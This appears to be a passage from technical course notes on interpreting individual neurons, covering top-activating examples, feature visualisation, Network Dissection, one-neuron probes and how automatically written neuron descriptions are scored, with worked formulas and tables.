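### Looking at the strongest examples

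The simplest method is to sort the recorded inputs by activation and look at the top ten or twenty. This takes almost no work, and the examples are real inputs. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out some drawbacks in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. It isn't obvious how many examples to keep, how to work out what they have in common, or which part of each one caused the activation. If the top photographs all show skiers, the neuron could be responding to snow, skis or bright jackets.

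The list of strongest examples also depends on how much text is searched. In 300 million tokens, one neuron that Gurnee and colleagues studied fired on phrases as varied as "prime factors" and "International Coven". In 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". More data made the list less representative because the top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens are only one token in every 500 million.

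The inputs that most activate a neuron also depend on the dataset searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the top sentences for one unit of BERT, a language model from 2018, and found a clear but different pattern in each dataset. The top sentences from questions on the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described dated events, and those from novels had characters pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

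To see how common this was, two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets for individual units, against 14% of the random sets, so they were mostly not imagining the patterns. But each unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora, and random directions produced patterns about as often as units did (82%).

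Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to how BERT's activations are arranged. Sentences from each corpus occupy their own region, and nearby sentences within a region tend to be about similar things. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together and resemble each other, even if the direction has no consistent meaning.

These units were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, where there was little reason to expect single coordinates to mean anything. The result shows that a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence of what a unit represents, though it doesn't show that MLP neurons are equally inconsistent across corpora. Anyone relying on such a set should try several corpora and check whether random directions produce equally coherent examples.

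A list of a gated neuron's highest activations also leaves out its negative ones, so such neurons need two lists. Neuroscientists have a similar problem. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes visual neurons in monkeys whose firing both rises above and falls below a baseline. Its method collects the least activating images as well as the most activating ones, because the most activating images alone would capture only half of these neurons' range.

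### How much of the effect the strongest inputs carry

Even a perfect account of the strongest inputs may cover little of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how little. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier, set each of its channels to zero in turn, and compared its performance on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with and without that channel. They defined a channel's impact on one image as

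impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

The change in accuracy is 1 if the network gets the image right only with the channel, −1 if it gets it right only without the channel, and 0 otherwise. This value is divided by the number of images that the full network gets right. The change in loss is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it, divided by the full network's total loss.

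Suppose the full network gets 40,000 images right and has a total loss of 50,000. On one image, removing a channel makes the answer wrong and raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.5. The change in accuracy is then 1/40,000, the change in loss is −1/50,000, and the impact is 0.0000225. A positive impact means the channel helped.

Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by the channel's average activation, ignored the signs of the impacts, and calculated what share of the total came from the top of the ranking. If all images mattered equally, the top 10% would carry 10% of the effect. The averages over all channels were:

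| Strongest images | Share of all images | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.46% |

An image among the 15 that activate a neuron most strongly has about 8.6 times the effect of an average image, but there are too few such images to account for much of the total effect. Yet MILAN, a program that writes descriptions of neurons, uses only the top 15 images, and a rival program, CLIP-Dissect, uses the top 100. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, with the top tenth of images accounting for 12% of it in the first layer and 39% in the last block.

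A neuron can respond to different things at weaker activations than at its strongest. Oikarinen and Weng divided a neuron's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into eight equal bands and counted which classes of image fell into each. Neuron 136 in the last block fires for snow and skiing at high values and for dog-like animals at lower ones, so someone who looked only at its top 15 images would call it a snow neuron and miss the dogs. Neuron 140 is a milder case. It fires for birds throughout its range, but for different kinds of bird at different strengths. They describe such neurons as weighted sums of concepts.

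The percentages can be misleading because the measure ignores signs. Thousands of small changes in either direction add up to a large total, even if they would mostly cancel out. An image's impact also depends on how close the network was to changing its answer, which has little to do with the neuron. Ranking by average activation may place images low if the channel fires strongly in only one small patch.

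Tigges and colleagues found influence concentrated at the extremes of a neuron's range in their language model, so ResNet-50 may not be typical of other networks.

An easy precaution is to sample examples from every activation band instead of only the top one, though this may make a neuron look less interpretable. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that accuracy on its interpretability test stayed high at all activation levels for the clearest SAE features, but dropped sharply from the strongest examples to the weakest for the others.

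### Synthesising an input

A researcher can also construct an input that makes the neuron fire as strongly as possible, which is called activation maximisation or feature visualisation. Erhan and colleagues set it out as an optimisation problem:

x* = arg max h(θ, x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h is the neuron's activation (in their paper, the weighted sum plus the bias, before the activation function), θ is the network's fixed weights and biases, and x is the image. The length ‖x‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, must equal a chosen number ρ. Without this limit, making the image brighter could raise the activation indefinitely.

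For a neuron in the first layer, the input of length ρ that produces the highest activation is the neuron's weight vector, rescaled to that length. With weights (3, 4) and ρ = 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a weighted sum of 5. Deeper neurons have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues started with random pixels and calculated how the activation would change with each one. They then moved the pixels a small step in the direction that raised the activation and rescaled the image to the required length. They repeated these steps until the activation had nearly stopped rising.

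The process can get stuck on a pattern that is only locally the best, so it was run from nine random starts for each neuron. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern on handwritten digits and on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide, but not on patches 20 pixels wide.

This method takes more computation than reading top examples, since each neuron needs its own series of forward and backward passes through the network. It is also harder to apply to text, because one token can't be changed gradually into another. However, it can separate features that occur together in photographs. For example, if a neuron responds to snow but not to skis, the method doesn't push the generated image towards including skis.

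Early results were often hard to recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added penalties that favour clearer images, and *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used a trained image generator to make the results look almost real. Some of what the second method's images show comes from the generator instead of the neuron, so looking more realistic doesn't necessarily make them better explanations.

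Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether such pictures can be trusted. They first showed that someone who controls the network can make the pictures show anything. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that distinguished photographs from synthetic images and switched a unit's behaviour accordingly. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its synthesised picture showed a doughnut. Altering the whole last layer this way lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Such tampering could badly mislead an outside auditor who relied on the pictures, although Geirhos and colleagues accept that it may rarely be plausible.

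Their test of an unmodified Inception-V1 is more worrying for ordinary use. They synthesised images for the class units in the last layer, fed them back in, and compared the resulting activations with those for photographs, layer by layer. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers. A photograph of a cat was about as similar to a synthetic cat as to a photograph of a pizza. The synthetic image does activate the cat unit, but apparently by a different route through the network than photographs of cats do.

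Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations doesn't determine the rest of a neuron's behaviour. For neural networks in general, it doesn't even guarantee that we can correctly predict whether a new input's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, so the pictures can still be useful. The same reasoning applies to top examples from a dataset, and neuron 136 shows that the problem occurs in practice. They advise using synthesised images to explore rather than to confirm, and looking at dataset examples as well.

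Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to combine the realism of dataset examples with the reach of synthesis. They argue that a fixed cut-off is brittle, since it favours images that barely pass and a small change can swap many of them. They instead give every image x a new probability:

q(x) = p(x) × e^(βs(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is how common image x is among natural images, s(x) is the neuron's activation on it, β sets how strongly activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90% of images have an activation of 0, 9% have 2 and 1% have 4. With β = 1, the share of images with an activation of 4 rises from 1% to about 26%, and the share with an activation of 2 rises from 9% to about 32%. A cut-off at 3 would have excluded the images with an activation of 2.

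In a toy problem, Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches at the same average activation. The reweighted distribution stayed closer to the original and changed less when they moved the target. They sample images from the reweighted distribution by steering a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, towards higher activation. They applied this method to SAE-type features in the vision model DINOv3. The method should also work on neurons, since it needs only a score for each image, but its results still depend on what the diffusion model has learned about natural images.

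### Matching activation maps to labelled concepts

With the methods described so far, a person has to decide what the examples have in common. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues used for the rotation experiment described earlier, automates that step by comparing each channel with 1,197 concepts marked in a set of images.

For each channel, they found the threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. They enlarged the channel's map to the size of the image and kept the region above the threshold. The score for a concept is the overlap between this region and the concept's marked pixels, divided by the area that either one covers. This is called intersection over union, or IoU. The overlaps and the combined areas are each added up over the whole dataset before dividing. For three made-up images and the concept "snow", the pixel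 counts might be:

| Image | Channel's region | Snow | Overlap | Combined area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 100 | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 600 | 1,500 | 350 | 1,750 |

The IoU is 350 / 1,750 = 0.20. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and label it with the concept that has the highest IoU.

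That is a low threshold. If the channel's region and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels gives an IoU of 0.04, so more than 90% of the region can lie outside the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of units meet even this threshold in ResNet, supposedly the most interpretable network in the study. But a low score doesn't always mean a poor match. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels and the channel's region covers 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.05, even if the whole region lies inside the concept.

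The method takes little compute because it needs only forward passes, but marking the pixels takes a lot of work. In a later version that Feucht and Bau describe, a segmentation model marks them and the threshold is the top 1% of activations. Both versions leave out weaker activations, so they would have the same problem with neuron 136.

Methods that label neurons from a fixed list of concepts also miss any concept that isn't on the list, and may assign the nearest one that is. Network Dissection labelled one channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". When raters judged its labels for AlexNet, they accepted 71% in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. Neurons in the first layer tend to respond to simple patterns, which the list covers poorly. For labels written by people, raters accepted 91% in the last layer and 82% in the first.

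In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) labelled neurons using only a list of the objects in each image, with no marked pixels. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A logic program then searched about two million Wikipedia categories for one that fitted the first group but not the second, and this became the neuron's label. They tested each label on new images from a web search.

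For the label "building", 89% of new building images activated the neuron, but so did 72% of the other images. The label "cross_walk" did much better, at 89% against 29%. On a further set of images, the difference was statistically significant for "cross_walk" but not for "building". Dalal and colleagues nevertheless counted both labels as confirmed at the first stage, because their rule used only the matching images.

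Even the better label can be a poor guide to what a particular image shows. If one image in 20 shows a crosswalk, only about 14% of the images that activate the "cross_walk" neuron will contain one. If buildings were equally rare, about 6% of the images that activate the "building" neuron would contain a building.

### Searching for a neuron that separates two kinds of text

Researchers can also start from a concept and look for a neuron that responds to it. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations, and a one-neuron probe uses the activation of just one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues used such probes to search seven language models for more than 100 features, such as whether a passage is in French.

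They first collect text with and without the feature. For a property of a whole passage, they average each neuron's activation over its tokens. They shortlist the neurons whose averages differ most between the two groups, fit a classifier to each candidate, and score the result on text they had set aside. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really are French) with recall (the share of French passages that the probe flags):

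F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a neuron fires on 90 of 100 French passages and on 30 non-French ones, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.82. Low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than French, or to several things, while low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns.

The search found a neuron for French and another that fires on the word "return" only in Go code. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model but changed it by only 0.2% in the largest. The search is fast, and the same labelled text works for any language model. But people have to choose and label the features in advance, and the result depends heavily on the comparison text. For example, a probe trained to tell politicians' names from random words may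 find a neuron for people in general.

Rare triggers are easy to miss. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its firings. Most of the rest were section headings. If headings make up one token in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 contrasting tokens will probably contain none, and the neuron will seem to respond only to titles. Similarly, the neurons for compound words such as "social security" separated the test phrases almost perfectly but fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases in a wider corpus.

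A neuron with a good score is only a candidate, and the next step is to run the model on ordinary text and see what else makes the neuron fire. The search can also miss neurons that matter. If two neurons carry the same information, a one-neuron probe selects only one of them, so finding the other requires removing the first and searching again.

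## Describing a neuron in words and scoring the description

To describe a neuron, a researcher collects inputs that make it fire and works out what they have in common. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, too many to describe by hand, so since 2023 researchers have mostly used another language model to write the descriptions. Checking the descriptions has been harder than writing them, because a description can fit the examples it came from and still be wrong about most of the other texts on which the neuron fires.

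### Explain, simulate and score

The standard procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Working at OpenAI, they tried to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and used the much larger GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to test them. (Having GPT-4 explain neurons was originally the idea of Nick Cammarata, whose essay in defence of neurons came three years later.) Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, another set of course notes, lay out the steps:

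1. GPT-2 XL reads 50,000 texts, and the researchers keep the 20 on which the neuron fires most strongly. GPT-4 sees these texts with their activations and writes a short description.
2. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, sees the description and some text but no activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The researchers compute the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones. This is the description's score.

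The simulator gives each number from 0 to 10 a probability, and the simulated activation is the weighted average. If it puts 70% on 8 and 30% on 6, the result is 7.4.

Suppose the description is "days of the week" and the text is "See you on Monday or Friday". With made-up activations, the comparison might look like this:

| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| See | 0 | 0 |
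| you | 0 | 0 |
| on | 1 | 0 |
| Monday | 9 | 8 |
| or | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 2 | 8 |

If a is the real activation, s the simulated one, and ā and s̄ their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

The score here is 56 / 72.7 = 0.77. Almost all of the shortfall from 1 comes from "Friday", where the description led the simulator to predict a strong activation but the neuron barely fired. If the simulator had predicted 2 there, the score would have been 0.99. Halving every original simulated value would leave the score at 0.77, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

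Bills and colleagues also proposed a more demanding score. They replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, run the model, and measure how far its next-token probabilities move. They then do the same with the neuron's average activation in place of the simulated ones:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the unmodified model's probabilities, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. If the average activation produces a divergence of 0.010 and the simulated activations produce one of 0.002, the score is 0.8. Computing this score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also worried that GPT-4 might write descriptions that only GPT-4 could use, so they checked that people preferred higher-scoring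 descriptions.

The descriptions scored 0.151 on average, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored badly. Scores were lower for neurons in later layers and dropped sharply for neurons in larger models. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those written by people.

OpenAI reported that "over 1,000" descriptions scored at least 0.8, and a later audit by researchers at Stanford counted about 1,700. Either figure is well under 1% of the neurons. OpenAI added that most of the neurons with these high-scoring descriptions were not very interesting.

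A low score doesn't show which step failed. The neuron may have no short description, GPT-4 may have missed a good one, or the simulator may have misapplied the one it was given. The results also date from 2023, and both GPT-4 and the model it described are now old.

Bills and colleagues then looked for directions that were easier to describe. They started from random directions and alternated between writing a description and adjusting the direction to raise its score. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons. But the neurons were fixed and couldn't be adjusted to improve their scores, so the gap doesn't show that the directions are better units.

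### How the best descriptions did on harder texts

In the Stanford audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues took 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 and treated each as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that matches the description and on nothing else.

They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fitted the description. The first set reveals cases where the description wrongly predicts firing, and the second reveals firings that the description doesn't cover.

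Here the description is used to predict when the neuron fires, so precision is the share of matching texts on which the neuron fires, and recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the description covers. Both terms had different meanings for one-neuron probes, where the neuron was used to predict the concept.

The descriptions tested were among the best 0.6%, and they had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. About a third of the texts that matched a description did not activate its neuron, and about half of the neuron's activations were on texts that did not match. For example, the neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

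The original score did not show which of the 300 descriptions were better, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. But every description in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to shrink when one quantity hardly varies, so this is limited evidence against the score. Pairing descriptions with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.00, so the descriptions did contain information about their own neurons.

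Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing. That is a strict standard for a description based on the strongest examples, because a neuron that fires at 9 on the names of weekdays and at 0.1 on many other things would get a low recall. Whether this is unfair depends on how much the weak activations matter. They matter little in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, according to Tigges and colleagues' pruning experiment, but nobody has shown this for GPT-2 XL.

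Part of the problem is that the descriptions are vaguely worded. More than 30% of Bills and colleagues' descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to tell what "pizza and related food items" excludes. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better. That would make the predictions exact, but fewer people could read the descriptions, and it would help only with neurons whose behaviour is simple enough to write as a program.

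(In a separate experiment, they found little evidence that the neurons cause the behaviour that their descriptions would suggest.)

### Why top and random texts miss rare errors

A description can score above 0.8 and still have a precision of 0.64 because of the texts used for scoring. Most neurons fire rarely, so a neuron would fire on few texts in a purely random sample. Bills and colleagues therefore scored each description on five texts that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones.

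Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", so its precision is 0.5 if the test has equal numbers of the two years. The five top texts all contain "2000", and the simulator gets them right. The error can come to light only if one of the five random texts happens to contain "2001". If a share p of all texts contain it, the probability of that is

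1 − (1 − p)⁵

which is roughly 5p when p is small. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance is 0.5%, so the faulty description gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time. It would take about 693 random texts to have an even chance of catching the mistake. Sampling texts that match the description catches it almost at once.

EleutherAI, an open research group that works on describing SAE features, also argues that simulation scoring is biased toward recall and that random counterexamples test precision poorly. The problem gets worse as features become rarer and more specific. A random text about gardening can't show whether a neuron fires on "Thursday" as well as "Wednesday", so the test needs near-miss counterexamples.

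### Which scores notice a bad description

Other researchers score descriptions with different measures, often without justifying the choice. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 of these measures into one framework, NeuronEval. They represent the neuron as a list of its activations, one for each input, and the description as a list of how well each input matches it. Each measure then compares the two lists.

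One example of the problem is a neuron that fires on images of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on images of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The right description is "pet".

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and precision gives "pet" the same score as "dog" or "cat". IoU, the overlap divided by the combined area, is highest for "pet".

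The most common way to check a description of a vision neuron is to show people the neuron's top images and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, so a description as loose as "animal" would pass. The acceptance rates for Network Dissection's labels in the previous section have this weakness.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks, which start from the labels of a concept that fits the neuron:

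- In the missing labels test, they delete each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- In the extra labels test, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad.

In both cases the description has got worse, so its score should fall. They counted how often each measure's score fell by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure passed if this happened more than 90% of the time in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ideal ones. The table gives the figures for real neurons.

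| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
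| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

(AUC measures how well one list ranks the other. AUPRC combines precision and recall over every possible threshold.)

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron fires on 5 of 10,000 inputs and the labels match it exactly. Doubling the number of positive labels adds five false ones. Accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the labels are still correct for nearly all the inputs where the neuron doesn't fire. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and IoU from 1 to 0.5, because neither includes those correct negatives.

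The two correlation rows are the relevant ones for Bills and colleagues' work. Correlation is a sound measure, and it fails here only when half the inputs come from the top of the neuron's activation range. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, using neurons whose function was already known, such as the class units of an image classifier. Correlation on a uniform sample scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1. Correlation on the top-and-random sample scored 0.66, slightly below recall.

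A measure can pass both checks and still be flawed. Cosine similarity, for instance, is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. The checks also use random labels, whereas real descriptions have systematic errors. But replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories gave essentially the same results.

A uniform sample is expensive if people do the rating, because most inputs they see will be irrelevant. *Beyond Top Activations*, a crowdsourced study from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, deals with this by importance sampling, showing raters the more informative inputs more often and then weighting their answers to cancel the bias. An input 50 times as likely to be picked counts for a fiftieth as much. Oversampling strong activations is therefore fine if the score corrects for it, which the top-and-random score doesn't do.

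### Descriptions with more than one part

Many neurons respond to more than one thing, so a description that names only one of them will be too narrow however well somebody words it. Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, from their work on ResNet-50, replace the single phrase with a weighted sum:

predicted activation = w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + …

Each c is how strongly a concept is present in the image, and each w is how much that concept adds to the predicted activation. Neuron 136 fires strongly for snow and more weakly for dog-like animals, so its explanation, with invented weights, might be 3 × snow + 1 × dog. This predicts an activation of 3 for a ski slope, 1 for a dog on a lawn and 4 for a dog in the snow. The description "snow" would predict no activation for the dog on the lawn, and "snow or dogs" would predict the same activation for that image as for the ski slope.

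Describing a neuron as a sum of concepts makes the description testable over the neuron's whole range. Oikarinen and Weng score it by correlation over whole images, with a model labelling which concepts are present. Correlation is one of the measures that later passed both sanity checks. But a sum with more terms will nearly always fit better, and with enough terms the explanation turns back into a list of numbers that nobody can take in, so a fair comparison has to limit the number of terms.

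*NeuronScope* (2026) divides a language-model neuron's strong activations into clusters with different meanings and describes each cluster separately. One neuron's activations split into a cluster about causation and another about the use of prepositions. A second model then revises each description over several rounds. This method can divide a neuron differently from Tigges and colleagues' modes, because it groups texts by meaning while the modes group firings by their causes and effects.

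### Describing every neuron in Llama 3.1

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, provides the largest set of descriptions for a more recent model. It covers all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. The two can be related. For example, one neuron's largest positive activations are on "east coast" and "eastern Sierra", and its largest negative ones are on places such as Portland and Puget Sound.

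The first of two changes to the basic procedure was to have the describing model, a specially trained GPT-4o-mini, write 25 candidate descriptions instead of one and keep the highest-scoring one. This makes a big difference. For one neuron, four of five candidates were vague phrases such as "specific terms related to technical information", with scores between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, a list of word fragments that included "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

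The second change is a small simulator trained to predict activations directly, which makes scoring that many candidates affordable. The whole project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

As a check on quality, a human expert described 100 neurons from the same examples. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. This comparison favours the automatic descriptions, because they were chosen from 25 attempts per neuron while the expert made about three, and because the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions. With an ordinary, larger Llama model as the simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's.

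The score drops from 0.61 to 0.38 for the same descriptions of the same neurons, so it depends on the simulator as much as on the description. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trained simulator can learn links between wording and activations that a human reader wouldn't recognise. Their 0.61 and the 0.151 from 2023 come from different models, texts and simulators, so the difference doesn't show a fourfold improvement.

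The scores also rest on 20 top texts and five random ones for each neuron, which favours top texts even more than Bills and colleagues' half-and-half mix. Choi and colleagues saw the effects when using the descriptions. They found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and some of the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on neurons firing below the range that the descriptions cover.

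That last finding is compatible with Tigges and colleagues' finding that influence is concentrated at the extremes. Their upper extreme is the top 3% of activations, which over billions of tokens includes vastly more cases than the 20 texts used to write the description. A firing can therefore be well inside the influential range and look nothing like those texts.

### Goodfire's four tests

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents that experiment on a neuron before describing it, and then tested the descriptions in four ways.

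In the detection test, a judge model reads a description and decides whether the neuron will fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the non-firing passages were random text, which EleutherAI warns is an easy case. If the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind, the judge would flag about 51 passages per 1,000, and the neuron would fire in only about one of them.

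The second test, mode classification, applies the same approach to a neuron's separate modes. It addresses a gap in detection, where a judge can correctly predict that a neuron will fire without knowing which mode is responsible.

The simulation test resembles Bills and colleagues' ablation score. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting back activations simulated from the description repairs some of that damage. The simulated activations recovered 73% of the added loss that could be restored. Unlike a correlation, this test penalises the model's simulated activations for errors according to how much those errors affect its predictions, not just their size. The 73% figure applies only where the neuron fires strongly, and Tigges and colleagues report that they can describe stronger firings more precisely.

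The last test, input synthesis, uses the description as a recipe for writing text. Goodfire used this method to write the text that produced higher activations than its own corpus. That is hard to do with a wrong description, but possible with one that is too narrow. For example, "black cat" would be a good recipe for a neuron that fires on all cats. Oikarinen and colleagues found this bias towards overly narrow descriptions in scores based on generated inputs generally. The usual test of MAIA, an agent that investigates vision neurons by generating and editing images, has the same bias. It compares a neuron's average activation on images generated from the description with its average on unrelated images, and the first average doesn't fall when the description leaves out half of what the neuron responds to.

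Each of the four tests therefore catches some errors that the others miss. A description that is too narrow should score badly on detection, because the neuron will fire in passages where the judge didn't expect it to. A description that is too broad is harder to catch, because random passages seldom contain the near misses that would expose it.

### What a description of firing leaves out

Even a perfect description of when a neuron fires doesn't show how the neuron affects the output. OpenAI's example is a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The description "fires on full stops" is equally accurate in both cases and would get the same score with any given simulator.

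The description of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron in Choi and colleagues' database doesn't mention John, so someone searching the database for whatever made the model write "John" would not find the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues' simulation test measures an effect on the model's predictions, but a simulated activation still passes through the neuron's own output vector. A description can therefore pass the test just by correctly predicting when and how strongly the neuron activates, even if nobody knows which tokens that vector promotes.

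## Measuring how closely activations track outputs

To relate a neuron to an output, a researcher records the neuron's activation and the network's output for each input, then measures how closely the two vary together. This is easy to do because it requires no change to the network, but it is harder to judge how informative the result is.

### Choosing the output

"Output" can mean several different numbers, and a neuron can track one of them closely and another hardly at all.

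Neurons in the last layer add to the logits almost directly, so logits are the output closest to what the neurons compute. But only the differences between logits affect the answer. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a neuron that raises every logit equally will correlate with the "ski resort" logit without making that answer more likely. Researchers avoid this problem by subtracting the logit of a competing answer, as Arora and colleagues do with "are" and "is".

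Probabilities are easier to interpret than logits, but they level off near 0 and 1. Suppose a network chooses between two scenes. A neuron's activations on five images are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the logit for "ski resort" exceeds the other scene's logit by 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. The correlation between the activation and this difference is exactly 1. The neuron's correlation with the probability of "ski resort" is only 0.73, because the probabilities are 0.5, 0.98 and three values just below 1.

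The loss depends on both the correct answer and the network's output. A neuron that pushes the output towards "ski resort" lowers the loss on images of ski resorts and raises it on images of glaciers. Over a mixed set of images these effects can cancel, so the neuron's activation may have almost no correlation with the loss even though it consistently promotes one answer.

When researchers compare activations with a yes-or-no label, such as whether the model refused a request, they often use a ranking measure. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) sorts sentences by a neuron's value at the last token and computes the average precision. This measure takes, at each labelled sentence, the share of sentences up to that point that have the label, and then averages those shares. If the labelled sentences come first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. The labels in that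 study describe the input sentences, so a high score is evidence about when the neuron fires, not about what the model outputs. For example, a neuron can track whether the input is in French without tracking whether the model replies in French, or the reverse.

### Correlation and selectivity

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measures how closely a neuron tracks a class by correlating the neuron's activation with the probability that the network gives to the class. Bills and colleagues used the same correlation to score descriptions, but with simulated activations instead of class probabilities. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compute the correlation for every class and keep the highest value.

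Searching many neurons and keeping the one with the highest correlation overstates how closely that neuron tracks the output. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, and even if none were related to the output, the best would reach a correlation of roughly 0.4 on 100 inputs by chance. A researcher who finds a neuron by searching should therefore measure its correlation again on new inputs.

The other common measure is the selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience:

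selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

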